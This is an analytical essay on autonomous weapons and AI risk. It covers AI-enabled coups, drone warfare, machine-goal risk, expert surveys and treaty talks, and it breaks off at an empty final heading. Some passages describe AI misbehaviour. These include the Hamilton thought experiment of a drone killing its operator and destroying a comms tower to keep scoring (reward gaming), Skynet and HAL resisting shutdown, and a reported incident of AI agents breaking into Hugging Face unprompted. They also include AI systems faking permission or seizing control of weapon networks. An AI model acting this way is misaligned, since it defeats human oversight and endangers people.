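*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that AI could remove this obstacle. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. The paper notes that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and that a few battalions were sometimes enough when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A plotter might therefore need to control only part of an automated army.

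They describe four ways to get that control. A head of state could insist that military robots put presidential orders above the law, perhaps while the country is rushing to prepare for war. A developer could secretly make the robots loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A hacker could take over many robots at once if they shared software. Somebody with far better AI than everyone else could use automated factories to build a private army before the government noticed.

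Robots with a secret loyalty would be carrying out a person's plan, though they might look like Skynet when they suddenly turned on the government that bought them. None of the four routes requires a machine with hostile aims of its own, so all of them fit the capability argument once it includes who gives the orders.

Forethought assumes AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as strategy and weapons development, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Secret loyalties and hidden factories depend heavily on that assumption. The first route depends on it less, because a drone can follow a president's orders without being better at strategy than human experts. It requires enough armed machines to overpower whoever resists, and a command system that lets one person direct them.

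In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues that autocrats' repression is limited today by their need for people to carry out orders, because there is a limit to how inhumane most people are willing to be. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by powerful AI, that could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen.

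The earlier figures on persistence show how far away that is. Keeping one small drone overhead took a fleet of five, with an average of 1.44 drones a day lost to crashes and breakdowns. At that rate, following each person in a city of a million would take five million drones, and the government would lose 1.44 million a day, while Ukraine makes about 27,000 a day. Amodei expects powerful AI to improve both drones and factories, but they would have to improve enormously.

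A government may not need to follow everybody, though. Following 1,000 opposition leaders, journalists and union organisers would take 5,000 drones. Replacing the 1,440 lost every day, at $500 each, would cost about $260 million a year. Many governments could afford that, although tracking phones would be much cheaper, and the drones would mainly add the threat of killing the people they follow.

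Amodei worries about democracies as well as autocracies. He mainly fears that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He still thinks democracies should have powerful military AI, within limits, because otherwise they could not resist autocracies that have it. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. His warnings are less convenient for him, since he also lists AI companies among those who might abuse such power.

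Weapons in use today are far from replacing a whole army. In Jacobin's September 2026 interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that even the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous, because people had decided to attack gas tanks and picked the petrol station. Sparrow, who teaches at Monash University and wants autonomous weapons banned, sees the reported civilian deaths and the widely available chip as the new elements. Like the Harpy, an American anti-ship missile can already find its own targets. It goes for the most valuable ship in a group, or the next one if another missile has already destroyed the first. People still decide to launch all these weapons, and they could refuse.

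### The people a drone force still needs

The political criticism would be much weaker if large drone forces continued to need large staffs. In the earlier example, launching 10,000 drones within an hour took 1,000 launch crew members and 100 supervisors. If most of them refused, the attack would fail. Plotters would also depend on mechanics, drivers and whoever runs the communications network.

The people who launch autonomous weapons may not know what they are being asked to do. A tank crew in Moscow in 1991 could see the crowd and talk to it. A launch crew 20 kilometres away might think it was taking part in an exercise, or that the targets were armed rebels. So the number of people who understand the order matters more than the size of the staff.

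Keeping a person in the decision does not solve this problem if that person can refuse but knows too little to have much reason to. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that "human in the loop" is coming to mean someone who presses a button with little idea of what the system is doing or why.

Requiring several people's consent to use the weapons would also weaken the criticism. Forethought suggests giving different officers control of small groups of weapons, so that a general would have to persuade the officers to use them all. Alternatively, orders for a large force to act together could require approval from several senior people, and a court might be able to veto them. The weapons could come from several suppliers, so that one dishonest company could not control them all.

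In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to act together, so neither can start a nuclear war alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, so the two-person rule doesn't protect against a rogue president. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would prevent a leader's coup only if it bound the leader, who would also have to be unable to secretly change the software or dismiss people who refuse.

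Requiring consent takes time, but the rule could exempt a base's defensive guns. Delaying a coup or a crackdown by a few minutes would rarely endanger the country.

Forethought would also like advanced military AI to refuse illegal orders. That would replace some of the protection soldiers provide, but it is hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims legal authority. Commanders may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse their orders, and a machine that wrongly refuses a lawful order would be resisting correction.

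Obedient weapons might even prevent some coups. Soldiers have often overthrown civilian governments, and a force that reliably obeyed an elected government could not join a mutiny. Automation could therefore make a country safer if its generals are likely to rebel, but more dangerous if its president wants to seize more power. The Soviet plotters were disobeying their president, so weapons controlled by Gorbachev would have stopped the coup, though the same weapons might have completed it if the defence minister had controlled them.

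### Whether leaders would go to war more readily

Relying on human soldiers can also restrain a government from going to war, because voters do not want them to die. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that autonomous weapons would remove a primary barrier to war, because leaders would no longer face the prospect of "body bags returning home".

Simmons-Edler and colleagues developed this argument a year later. They expected more wars even if autonomous forces killed no more civilians than ordinary armies do. A strong country could invade a weak one with less opposition at home, and evenly matched rivals could more easily start small clashes, some of which might escalate. The weaker side, unable to kill the invader's soldiers, might turn to terrorism against the invader's civilians. Better software would make the problem worse, because more capable weapons could replace more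 soldiers.

The proposed remedy is to require a significant number of people on the battlefield. A government would then have to put its soldiers in danger partly to make its leaders hesitate to use force, and few governments are likely to explain that to soldiers' families when machines could have gone instead.

Horowitz points out that people had the same worry about artillery and crewed aircraft. That is a reason to be cautious about the prediction, though it does not show that the earlier worries were wrong.

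During the American intervention in Libya in 2011, the low risk to soldiers helped President Obama avoid a legal check as well as a political one. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who enters "hostilities" without the approval of Congress to end them after 60 days. When that deadline passed, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because it involved no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. However, the case is about continuing a war rather than starting one, and crewed aircraft did much of the bombing.

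The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018. The strikes put no pilots in danger, and the campaign continued through two presidencies and into a third. It is hard to say how much the campaign depended on drones, because nobody knows whether the government would otherwise have sent bombers, sent commandos or done nothing.

Surveys have generally found that people are more willing to support military action when it puts no soldiers at risk. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that such studies may overstate the effect. Leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict, so people who read that a government will use drones may also assume the mission is small or easy, and support it partly for that reason.

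Public opposition to using force also depends on the risk to civilians. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, harm to civilians was the strongest reason for opposing a strike in one survey experiment, and people were more comfortable with force that seemed precise. Accurate autonomous weapons could therefore lower opposition both by keeping soldiers away from the fighting and by appearing to spare civilians, though a massacre could quickly reverse the second effect.

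The public may hold the operators of an autonomous weapon less responsible when something goes wrong. In survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that people blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths the more autonomous the drone was. For the decision to go to war, it matters more whether the blame shifts to the leader who ordered the attack.

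### Whether fewer casualties also make restraint easier

A leader who loses a machine has less reason to retaliate than one who loses a crew. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team advised a commander after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and none recommended military strikes. The other three learned that its crew of four had died, and all recommended strikes.

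There were only seven teams, but if three of them would have recommended strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew was 1 in 35. Real events fit the pattern too. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

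This evidence addresses only part of the argument, because the teams were deciding how to respond to the loss of an aircraft, not whether to send it. Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones make leaders willing to use force in more situations. According to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), he thinks the resulting confrontations are more common but have not necessarily escalated, and he leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

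The total number of wars depends on how many confrontations occur and how likely each one is to become a war. If drones triple the number of confrontations, the total falls only if each one is less than a third as likely to become a war. If ten confrontations with crewed aircraft each have a 6 per cent chance of leading to war, they would cause 0.6 wars on average. Thirty drone confrontations would cause 0.3 at 1 per cent each, but 0.9 at 3 per cent. No study has measured these numbers for autonomous weapons.

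It is even less clear whether autonomous forces would make it easier to end a war. A leader whose soldiers have died may keep fighting to avoid admitting that they died for nothing, and a leader who has lost only drones does not have that reason to continue. But casualties can also force a government to withdraw. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton announced within days that American troops would leave Somalia by the following March. A government losing only machines would face less of that pressure and could keep fighting for as long as it was willing to pay for replacements.

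## Whether setting machine goals aside understates the risk

In all the dangers described so far, people chose the machines' aims, and the harm came either from those aims or from accidents. These cases are enough to show that a catastrophe does not require rogue machine goals, but not to estimate how likely such goals are or how much harm they could do.

Leaving out a real danger understates the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period there is a 5 per cent chance that people will cause a catastrophe with autonomous weapons, and a 3 per cent chance that an AI system will cause one in pursuit of its own aims. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is about 7.9 per cent, so someone who counts only the first misses more than a third of the total. They may not be independent, though, because an army of machines that obeys whoever has the right codes will also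 obey an AI system that has them.

### Skynet's motive

In *AI Risk Is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) argues that people who worry about machine goals have been too quick to reject the comparison with the films. The case for worrying requires only the claims that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. According to skluug, the same two claims make the films' story plausible.

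Specialists often reject the comparison because they think it implies that machines will come to hate people. The journalist Kelsey Piper, for example, mocked stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". But skluug points out that Skynet never expresses hatred. In the first film it classes all people as a threat, and in the second it attacks because its operators are trying to switch it off. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, similarly turns on its crew when they discuss shutting it down, because it calculates that this would endanger the mission.

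Systems with very different goals can have reason to take some of the same steps, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. An AI system whose only goal is to deliver supplies to a port would have reason to stay on, because the deliveries stop if somebody switches it off. It would also benefit from having more lorries and from preventing anyone from changing its goal. A system designed to prove theorems would have the same reason to stay on, and neither system would need to feel fear or anger.

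This reasoning applies to a system that plans well and gives weight only to its goal. It does not prove that engineers will build one, because they can train systems to accept correction. They have to find out by testing how well that training works.

### Arguments about the comparison

Some specialists think the films make the machines too weak. *Your Essential Guide to the Rise of the Intelligent Machines*, an article in The Conversation, says the Terminator is strong, armoured and implacable but lacks "extreme intelligence", the one quality people need to worry about. The blogger accepts that the films show a roughly fair fight, probably because there would be no story otherwise, and replies that the real danger is therefore "worse than Terminator".

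That reply deals with the size of the danger, but the films' resistance fighters could still mislead people into thinking the answer is to prepare for a war against robots. The journalist Matthew Yglesias draws a better lesson in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). Skynet's operators try to switch it off too late, so people have to solve the problem before they build such a system. He also likes the third film's suggestion that destroying one laboratory only delays Skynet, because rival armed forces have strong reasons to keep developing military AI.

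The comparison probably works better with voters than with engineers and officials. Most voters know the Terminator films, and skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped build support for defending the Earth against asteroids. But those two films came out after astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter, and Ord is not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. Engineers and officials may stop listening when they hear the title of an action film, or suspect the speaker got the idea from a film.

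In skluug's view, most people who deny the comparison really do so because they fear sounding crazy. The post calls this dishonest. It also calls it short-sighted, because a speaker who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes machines killing everyone will only confuse people. The criticism about confusion is stronger than the one about dishonesty. Whether two things are alike depends on which features matter, and a specialist who sees gun-carrying androids as the films' main feature can honestly say that the real danger is different.

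Campaigners against autonomous weapons reject the Terminator comparison because they think killing machines are dangerous even without Skynet. Specialists in machine-goal risk reject it because they think a system like Skynet wouldn't need killing machines to be dangerous.

### Recognition software and general agents

A drone's targeting software is very different from Skynet. The Zaporizhzhia drone's software, for example, seems only to have searched for certain kinds of object and steered towards one. Software like this has no plans for after the attack, and it cannot try to avoid being switched off because nothing in its calculations represents that. Similarly, a chess program will try to capture the opponent's queen but won't stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because its calculations cover only the game.

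Making the software more accurate or putting it in a million drones would not change this. Slow Boring makes the same distinction, noting that nobody expects AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, to declare war on humanity.

General AI agents are a more plausible source of risk from machine goals. They can write and run code, use other software and change their plans when something blocks them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. Agents that can do this have a planning ability that a drone's recognition software lacks, though trying to do well in a test is very different from trying to exterminate humanity.

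The two kinds of system are easy to confuse. Rebecca Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) goes straight from that break-in to the Zaporizhzhia strike. Gordon asks readers to imagine armed agents escaping the limits that armies place on them, then writes that this is "happening already" in Ukraine. But the drone does not seem to have escaped any limits, since people sent it to the petrol station and decided which kinds of object it should look for.

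An army could nevertheless put a general agent in charge of simple drones. If commanders let the agent plan an operation and send thousands of drones to the areas it selected, each drone would be as simple as before, but the agent directing the whole force might have different aims from the commanders. Armed forces are already interested in general models. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to place on military uses of its AI.

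### The drone that killed its operator

In 2023 a story about a US Air Force drone seemed to show that a weapon had already attacked its own side. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the service's AI testing, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. In the story, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbade an attack. The drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send orders.

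News organisations around the world reported this as the result of a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

The reasoning in it can still be checked with invented numbers. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but its operator forbids three of the attacks. If it obeys, it earns 70 points. If it kills the operator and attacks all ten sites, it earns 100. A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator would reduce that to 50, making obedience the better choice. But destroying the tower also stops the orders, and if the trainers haven't thought to penalise that, the drone can still earn 100 by destroying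 the tower and attacking all ten sites.

This only works if the drone may attack when it receives no message from the operator. If it needed permission for each attack, killing the operator or destroying the tower would leave it with no points. Silence counts as permission for a supervised weapon, because it attacks unless somebody stops it. The same is true of a weapon designed to carry on after jamming cuts its radio link. Requiring permission removes this incentive, but a more capable system might then have a reason to fake the permission.

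The drone would also need some way to learn that the operator was reducing its score. It could learn this by trial and error over many simulated flights if the programmers had included an operator and a tower it could attack. Software that only recognises missile sites in pictures could never learn this. The story is a reasonable warning about training weapons to maximise a score, but it does not apply to every weapon that selects its own targets.

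### What an army of machines would add

Some accounts of the risk from machine goals include control of armies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which AI systems seek influence, and a Vox article took this to mean influence over people through persuasion. In a reply quoted by skluug, Christiano explained that "influence" also covered control of resources, and he gave control of the military as a central example.

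An AI system trying to use today's armies against its makers would mostly have to deceive or persuade soldiers, some of whom would ask questions or refuse. If the army consisted largely of autonomous weapons, the system would only have to send commands that the weapons accepted. It might be able to do this because officers had assigned it to direct the weapons, or because it had broken into their network. Much the same weakness would help a small group of people seize power.

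Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, warns that people, or AI systems acting on their own, could misuse autonomous weapons to cause mass casualties. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the coup of September 1973 in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. A sufficiently capable AI system might one day organise something similar remotely. The Chilean plotters needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, but a system that controlled autonomous weapons might need very few.

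Critics of this argument answer that a misaligned system might not need anyone else's weapons. If it were far more intelligent than people, it could pay people or trick them into helping, attack computer networks, or find a method nobody had considered. Chin maps out one scenario, from a work of fiction, in which a superintelligent system creates biological weapons and builds its own drones. Chin admits that people who argue for a sudden takeover rarely explain the physical steps. They tend to assume that a superintelligent system would find a way.

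How much autonomous weapons add to the risk from a misaligned AI system depends on how capable the system is. The added risk is the chance that the system tries to seize control, multiplied by how much the weapons raise its chance of success. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 2 per cent. If a moderately capable system would succeed 5 per cent of the time without the weapons and 40 per cent with them, the weapons add 0.7 percentage points to the risk. If a much more capable system would succeed 90 per cent of the time without them and 95 per cent with them, they add only 0.1 points, although the total risk is more than twice as high. The weapons therefore add the most risk when a system is capable enough to take control of them but unlikely to succeed without them.

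Today's small drones would be a poor choice for a system trying to hold on to power, because they depend on people to charge, repair and launch them. A system that took them over might manage one surprise attack, but it would then have to get people to work for it. Skynet attacks with nuclear missiles, which don't have to be prepared for another flight because each is used only once.

The chance of an attempt depends on general AI systems rather than on drones. Even if that chance is low today, it may rise, because AI companies are working to make those systems more capable. If an army spends ten years replacing soldiers with machines, the chance of an attempt will then depend on the AI systems that exist by that time.

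### How experts compare the two dangers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy or privacy.

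| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |

The experts put weapons-related harm slightly ahead of AI pursuing its own goals. The gap of about four percentage points is too small to mean much, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the weapons figure runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. The two estimates also came from different but overlapping groups, because each expert rated only familiar subjects. 84 experts claimed expertise in the weapons category and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals.

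AI pursuing its own goals is missing from the study's list of the five most severe risks, but this doesn't show that the experts were unconcerned about it, because the list ranks risks by average severity, including milder outcomes. The experts gave false or misleading information, which is on the list, a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, well below their figure for AI pursuing its own goals.

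The weapons category is a poor measure of the danger from autonomous weapons. It also covers malicious software and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so an expert could give it a high rating without thinking about drones. An expensive series of cyberattacks could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. One expert argued that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to over $100 billion in five years.

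The category of dangerous capabilities mixes the two dangers, because it includes harm from misuse, misaligned systems and accidents. One expert who commented on it thought that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. People have chosen nearly all the targets in that war.

The experts disagreed sharply about AI pursuing its own goals. Some doubted that AI has goals at all. One thought that by 2030 AI systems would be able to complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and that this would be enough for a misaligned system to carry out a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrower systems, each pursuing something like profit or a stable power grid, to cause many smaller disasters.

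All these probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts are not proven forecasters and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people. The study is more useful as a comparison than as a forecast. It provides no evidence that specialists regard machine goals as a distraction from the real danger of weapons. The experts answered before the break-in at Hugging Face, so their answers do not reflect it.

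### Whether science fiction shapes opinion

Both sides of the weapons debate have assumed that films affect public opinion. Campaigners use the phrase "killer robots" to attract attention, and their opponents accuse them of exploiting science fiction to frighten people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this assumption in a 2018 study, which they described on the politics website Good Authority.

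Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and asked which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The survey also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views. Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

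People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just answered questions about the films. The link with viewing habits is weak evidence that the films influenced them, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines that go wrong. The stronger opposition after the reminder is better evidence that the films had some influence, but only on a small group of enthusiasts.

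Science fiction may still have influenced everyone else, despite the lack of an overall effect. The experiment measured the effect of a questionnaire that reminded people of films they already knew. Almost every American adult has grown up with stories about dangerous robots, and no survey can compare them with similar Americans who haven't. Still, when the researchers asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and moral or tactical reasons were more common.

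An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that people were about as likely to support the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever anyone calls them.

Information about what the weapons are for seems to matter more. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61 per cent supported autonomous weapons that would protect US soldiers and work better than the alternatives. Support was 41 per cent when the weapons were for attack and no more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz likewise reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that support rises when people hear that the weapons are necessary.

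The newest large survey, by Jungherr and colleagues, covered 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. It asked about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, which was the least popular use in every country. But people who saw greater risks in AI in general were more supportive of its military uses overall, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity because they think AI is dangerous.

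If that explanation is right, warning the public about Skynet could lead some people to want their own country to build military AI first. The survey cannot establish this because it had no questions about films. Its measure of perceived risk also combined threats to humanity's existence with worries about jobs, voter manipulation and loss of control over people's lives. None of these studies tested whether comparing AI to *The Terminator* makes people take the risk from machine goals more seriously, which is the main point on which skluug and the specialists disagree.

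## What each account of the danger implies for weapons rules

A government that fears machines with goals of their own needs different rules from one that fears a rival's cheap drones. Most proposed limits on autonomous weapons address only one or two dangers.

### Matching rules to dangers

The usual remedy for speed is a person who can stop the weapon, which helps only if that person has time to look. In the earlier example, a supervisor with a hundred drones had 12 seconds to check each attack. If a rule required at least 30 seconds, one supervisor could handle only 40 drones in the same 20 minutes, and an attack with 10,000 drones would need 250 supervisors instead of 100. The extra 150 people would be a small burden, because launching the drones already took 1,000. But the rule would also forbid weapons that keep choosing targets after jamming cuts their radio link.

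A mandatory pause before any strike across a border would be a better way to prevent a flash war, because it would leave defensive guns free to fire. But the pause would exist only in software, so neither side could see whether the other had installed it, and each might suspect the other of planning to remove it in a crisis.

If persistence is the danger, the matching rule would limit how long a weapon may search and how large an area it may cover, and require it to shut itself down when the time is up. Automatic shutdown needs no radio link, so jamming cannot prevent it. The CCW's 1996 rules on mines offer a precedent. They require at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days.

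Owners could easily get round a time limit by sending replacements. On the earlier figures, a drone that searches for eight hours has a 55 per cent chance of meeting a civilian vehicle that its software would mistake for a military one. A one-hour limit cuts each drone's chance to about 10 per cent, but eight drones searching for an hour each, one after another, bring the combined chance back to 55 per cent. The limit protects civilians only if somebody checks who is in the area before each launch.

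Testing is the obvious way to address poor discrimination, but it would require many trials. In the earlier example of a town where few people were lawful targets, the acceptable limit was wrongly flagging about 0.2 per cent of civilians. To be 95 per cent confident that the software met this standard, testers would have to try it on about 1,500 civilians without an error. They would have to repeat the test each time developers retrained the software, and an army at war may not wait for the results.

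A ban on targeting people would avoid the hardest judgements, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Weapons that attack only warships or radars would also be easier to test. The ban would do less to protect people inside or beside those targets.

These rules would do little about the danger from machine goals, which comes mainly from general AI systems. A rule to address it would keep general AI out of command. An AI system could propose attacks, but weapons would accept launch orders only from people. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping similarly agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

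That principle is harder to apply to drones. An officer who approves hundreds of proposed attacks in an hour has little real command over them, and a capable AI system might deceive the officer or break into the network. A rule requiring several people's approval would be harder to defeat and would also make a coup more difficult.

### A ban on only the smallest weapons

A more unusual proposal, prompted by the danger from large numbers, is to ban only autonomous weapons below a set size and explosive payload, which would rule out small weapons designed to kill people. Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed it in late 2019 at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark. Russell, who took part, recalls that they seemed to be making no progress until they began to consider compromises such as this one.

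The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had designed a bullet that exploded inside its victim, and Russian diplomats feared that such a cruel weapon could start an arms race. They called a meeting, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell writes that the ban still holds, at least approximately.

Russell sees two advantages in a modern version. It could prevent swarms from becoming weapons of mass destruction, and it would let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none would need to fear a surprise from a rival. Governments that reject a total ban might therefore accept it.

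Russell still considers a ban on only small weapons far from ideal. Governments would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would keep pushing against the limit, and a black market would probably emerge. Russell thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. The chemical ban, for example, covers even the wartime use of irritants that many countries allow their police to use.

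Which weapons a ban covered would depend on where governments set the limit. The Kargu-2 carries about 3 pounds of explosive, more than three times the 400-gram limit from 1868, so a ban that copied that limit would allow it. A higher limit could cover the small attack drones that Ukraine and Russia make by the million, but only those that choose their own targets, not the piloted ones. An inspector can weigh a drone but can't tell from its weight whether it selects its own targets, and the owner might be able to change that later with new software.

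Even so, the limit would make a very large attack harder to hide. A million of the tiny weapons Russell imagines might fit in one shipping container, while a million of today's attack drones would need about 770. A government could still move that many containers, but a terrorist group probably could not. Terrorists would not obey the treaty, so it would help against them mainly by stopping governments from making millions of tiny weapons that they could buy or steal.

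### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its proposal on how weapons behave and what they attack, rather than on their size. In 2021 it recommended two bans and a set of limits. One ban would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

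All other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The rules would also limit the duration, area and scale of their operation, and require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from 18 November, warned governments to "act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

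The strike in Zaporizhzhia shows why the limits matter as well as the bans. If the Ukrainian account is right, the software was looking for objects such as propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people might not have applied. But the attack would have broken both limits, because a petrol station's propane tanks are not military by nature and there were civilians all around them.

| Danger | Ban on only the smallest weapons | Red Cross proposal |
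|---|---|---|
| Flash war | Little effect | Requires supervision, but machines may still fight machines |
| Long searches | Little effect | Limits time and area |
| Mistaken targets | Helps only with small weapons | Bans attacks on people and restricts other targets |
| Mass killing with large numbers | Helps if the limit is high enough | Bans the attack, but not large stocks of anti-vehicle drones |
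| Seizure of power by a few people | Removes one possible tool | Few direct safeguards |
| Machine goals | No effect | Covers unpredictable weapons, but not AI that directs predictable ones |

The gap on numbers could be serious because a government could legally build a million autonomous drones that recognise only tanks, then load software that recognises people. Using them would then be illegal under the Red Cross proposal, but the weapons would already exist. A size limit, if governments kept to it, would make such an attack harder to prepare.

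The CCW applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A protocol with the same scope would not protect protesters from their own government, however strictly it banned attacks on people. They would have to rely on human rights law, which a government prepared to massacre them would already be breaking.

A flash war could begin without breaking the proposal's rules on targets. If two groups of drones attacked only each other over an empty sea, every target would be military and no civilian would be nearby. In theory, supervisors could switch the drones off, but they might not have time to understand what was happening.

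### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's expert group adopted the report of its 2024–2026 talks on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The treaty's 128 members then had to decide at a November review conference in Geneva what to do next. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

Seven countries from different regions wanted negotiators to produce a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 2028 instead, with 15 days of negotiations each year. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, sees the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

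The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker agreement. Members gave themselves two more years to draft an "instrument", but left its legal force undecided. It might be a political declaration, which would not bind any country, unlike a CCW protocol, which binds the countries that join it.

In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. The experts' previous task, set in 2023, was only to formulate elements of an instrument, so drafting one is progress, but governments have again postponed the hardest question.

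The positions of the main states explain why:

- **Supporters of a treaty.** Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the conference. Russell counted 30 in 2022, though the two counts may use different criteria.
- **The United States.** It was among the countries that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. In 2021 it had proposed a non-binding code of conduct.
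- **Russia.** By Russell's 2022 account, it joined the United States in arguing that a ban was unnecessary, with some support from Britain, Israel and Australia.
- **China.** In a 2018 position paper for the CCW, it described the weapons of concern as ones that nobody can stop once they start and that can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

China's description is closer to Skynet than to any drone now in use. A ban based on it would not cover the Harpy, the Kargu-2 or almost any other weapon that worries Russell. If negotiators base their definition on runaway machines, they could exempt the weapons that governments are buying.

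Russell hopes that self-interest will eventually change American and British minds, as it did with biological weapons. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would reduce American security, and renounced them in 1969. The comparison is harder to sustain now that the United States is buying small attack drones by the hundred thousand. Most of the evidence suggests that people will choose the drones' targets, but the government clearly sees cheap drones as useful to itself as well as to its enemies.

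If the Geneva talks fail, Russell expects the negotiations to move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity. The Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after another consensus-based forum had failed to agree on it, but the treaty has still not entered into force. Countries that object to an autonomous weapons treaty could also refuse to join it, however many others vote for it.

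### Anthropic and the Pentagon

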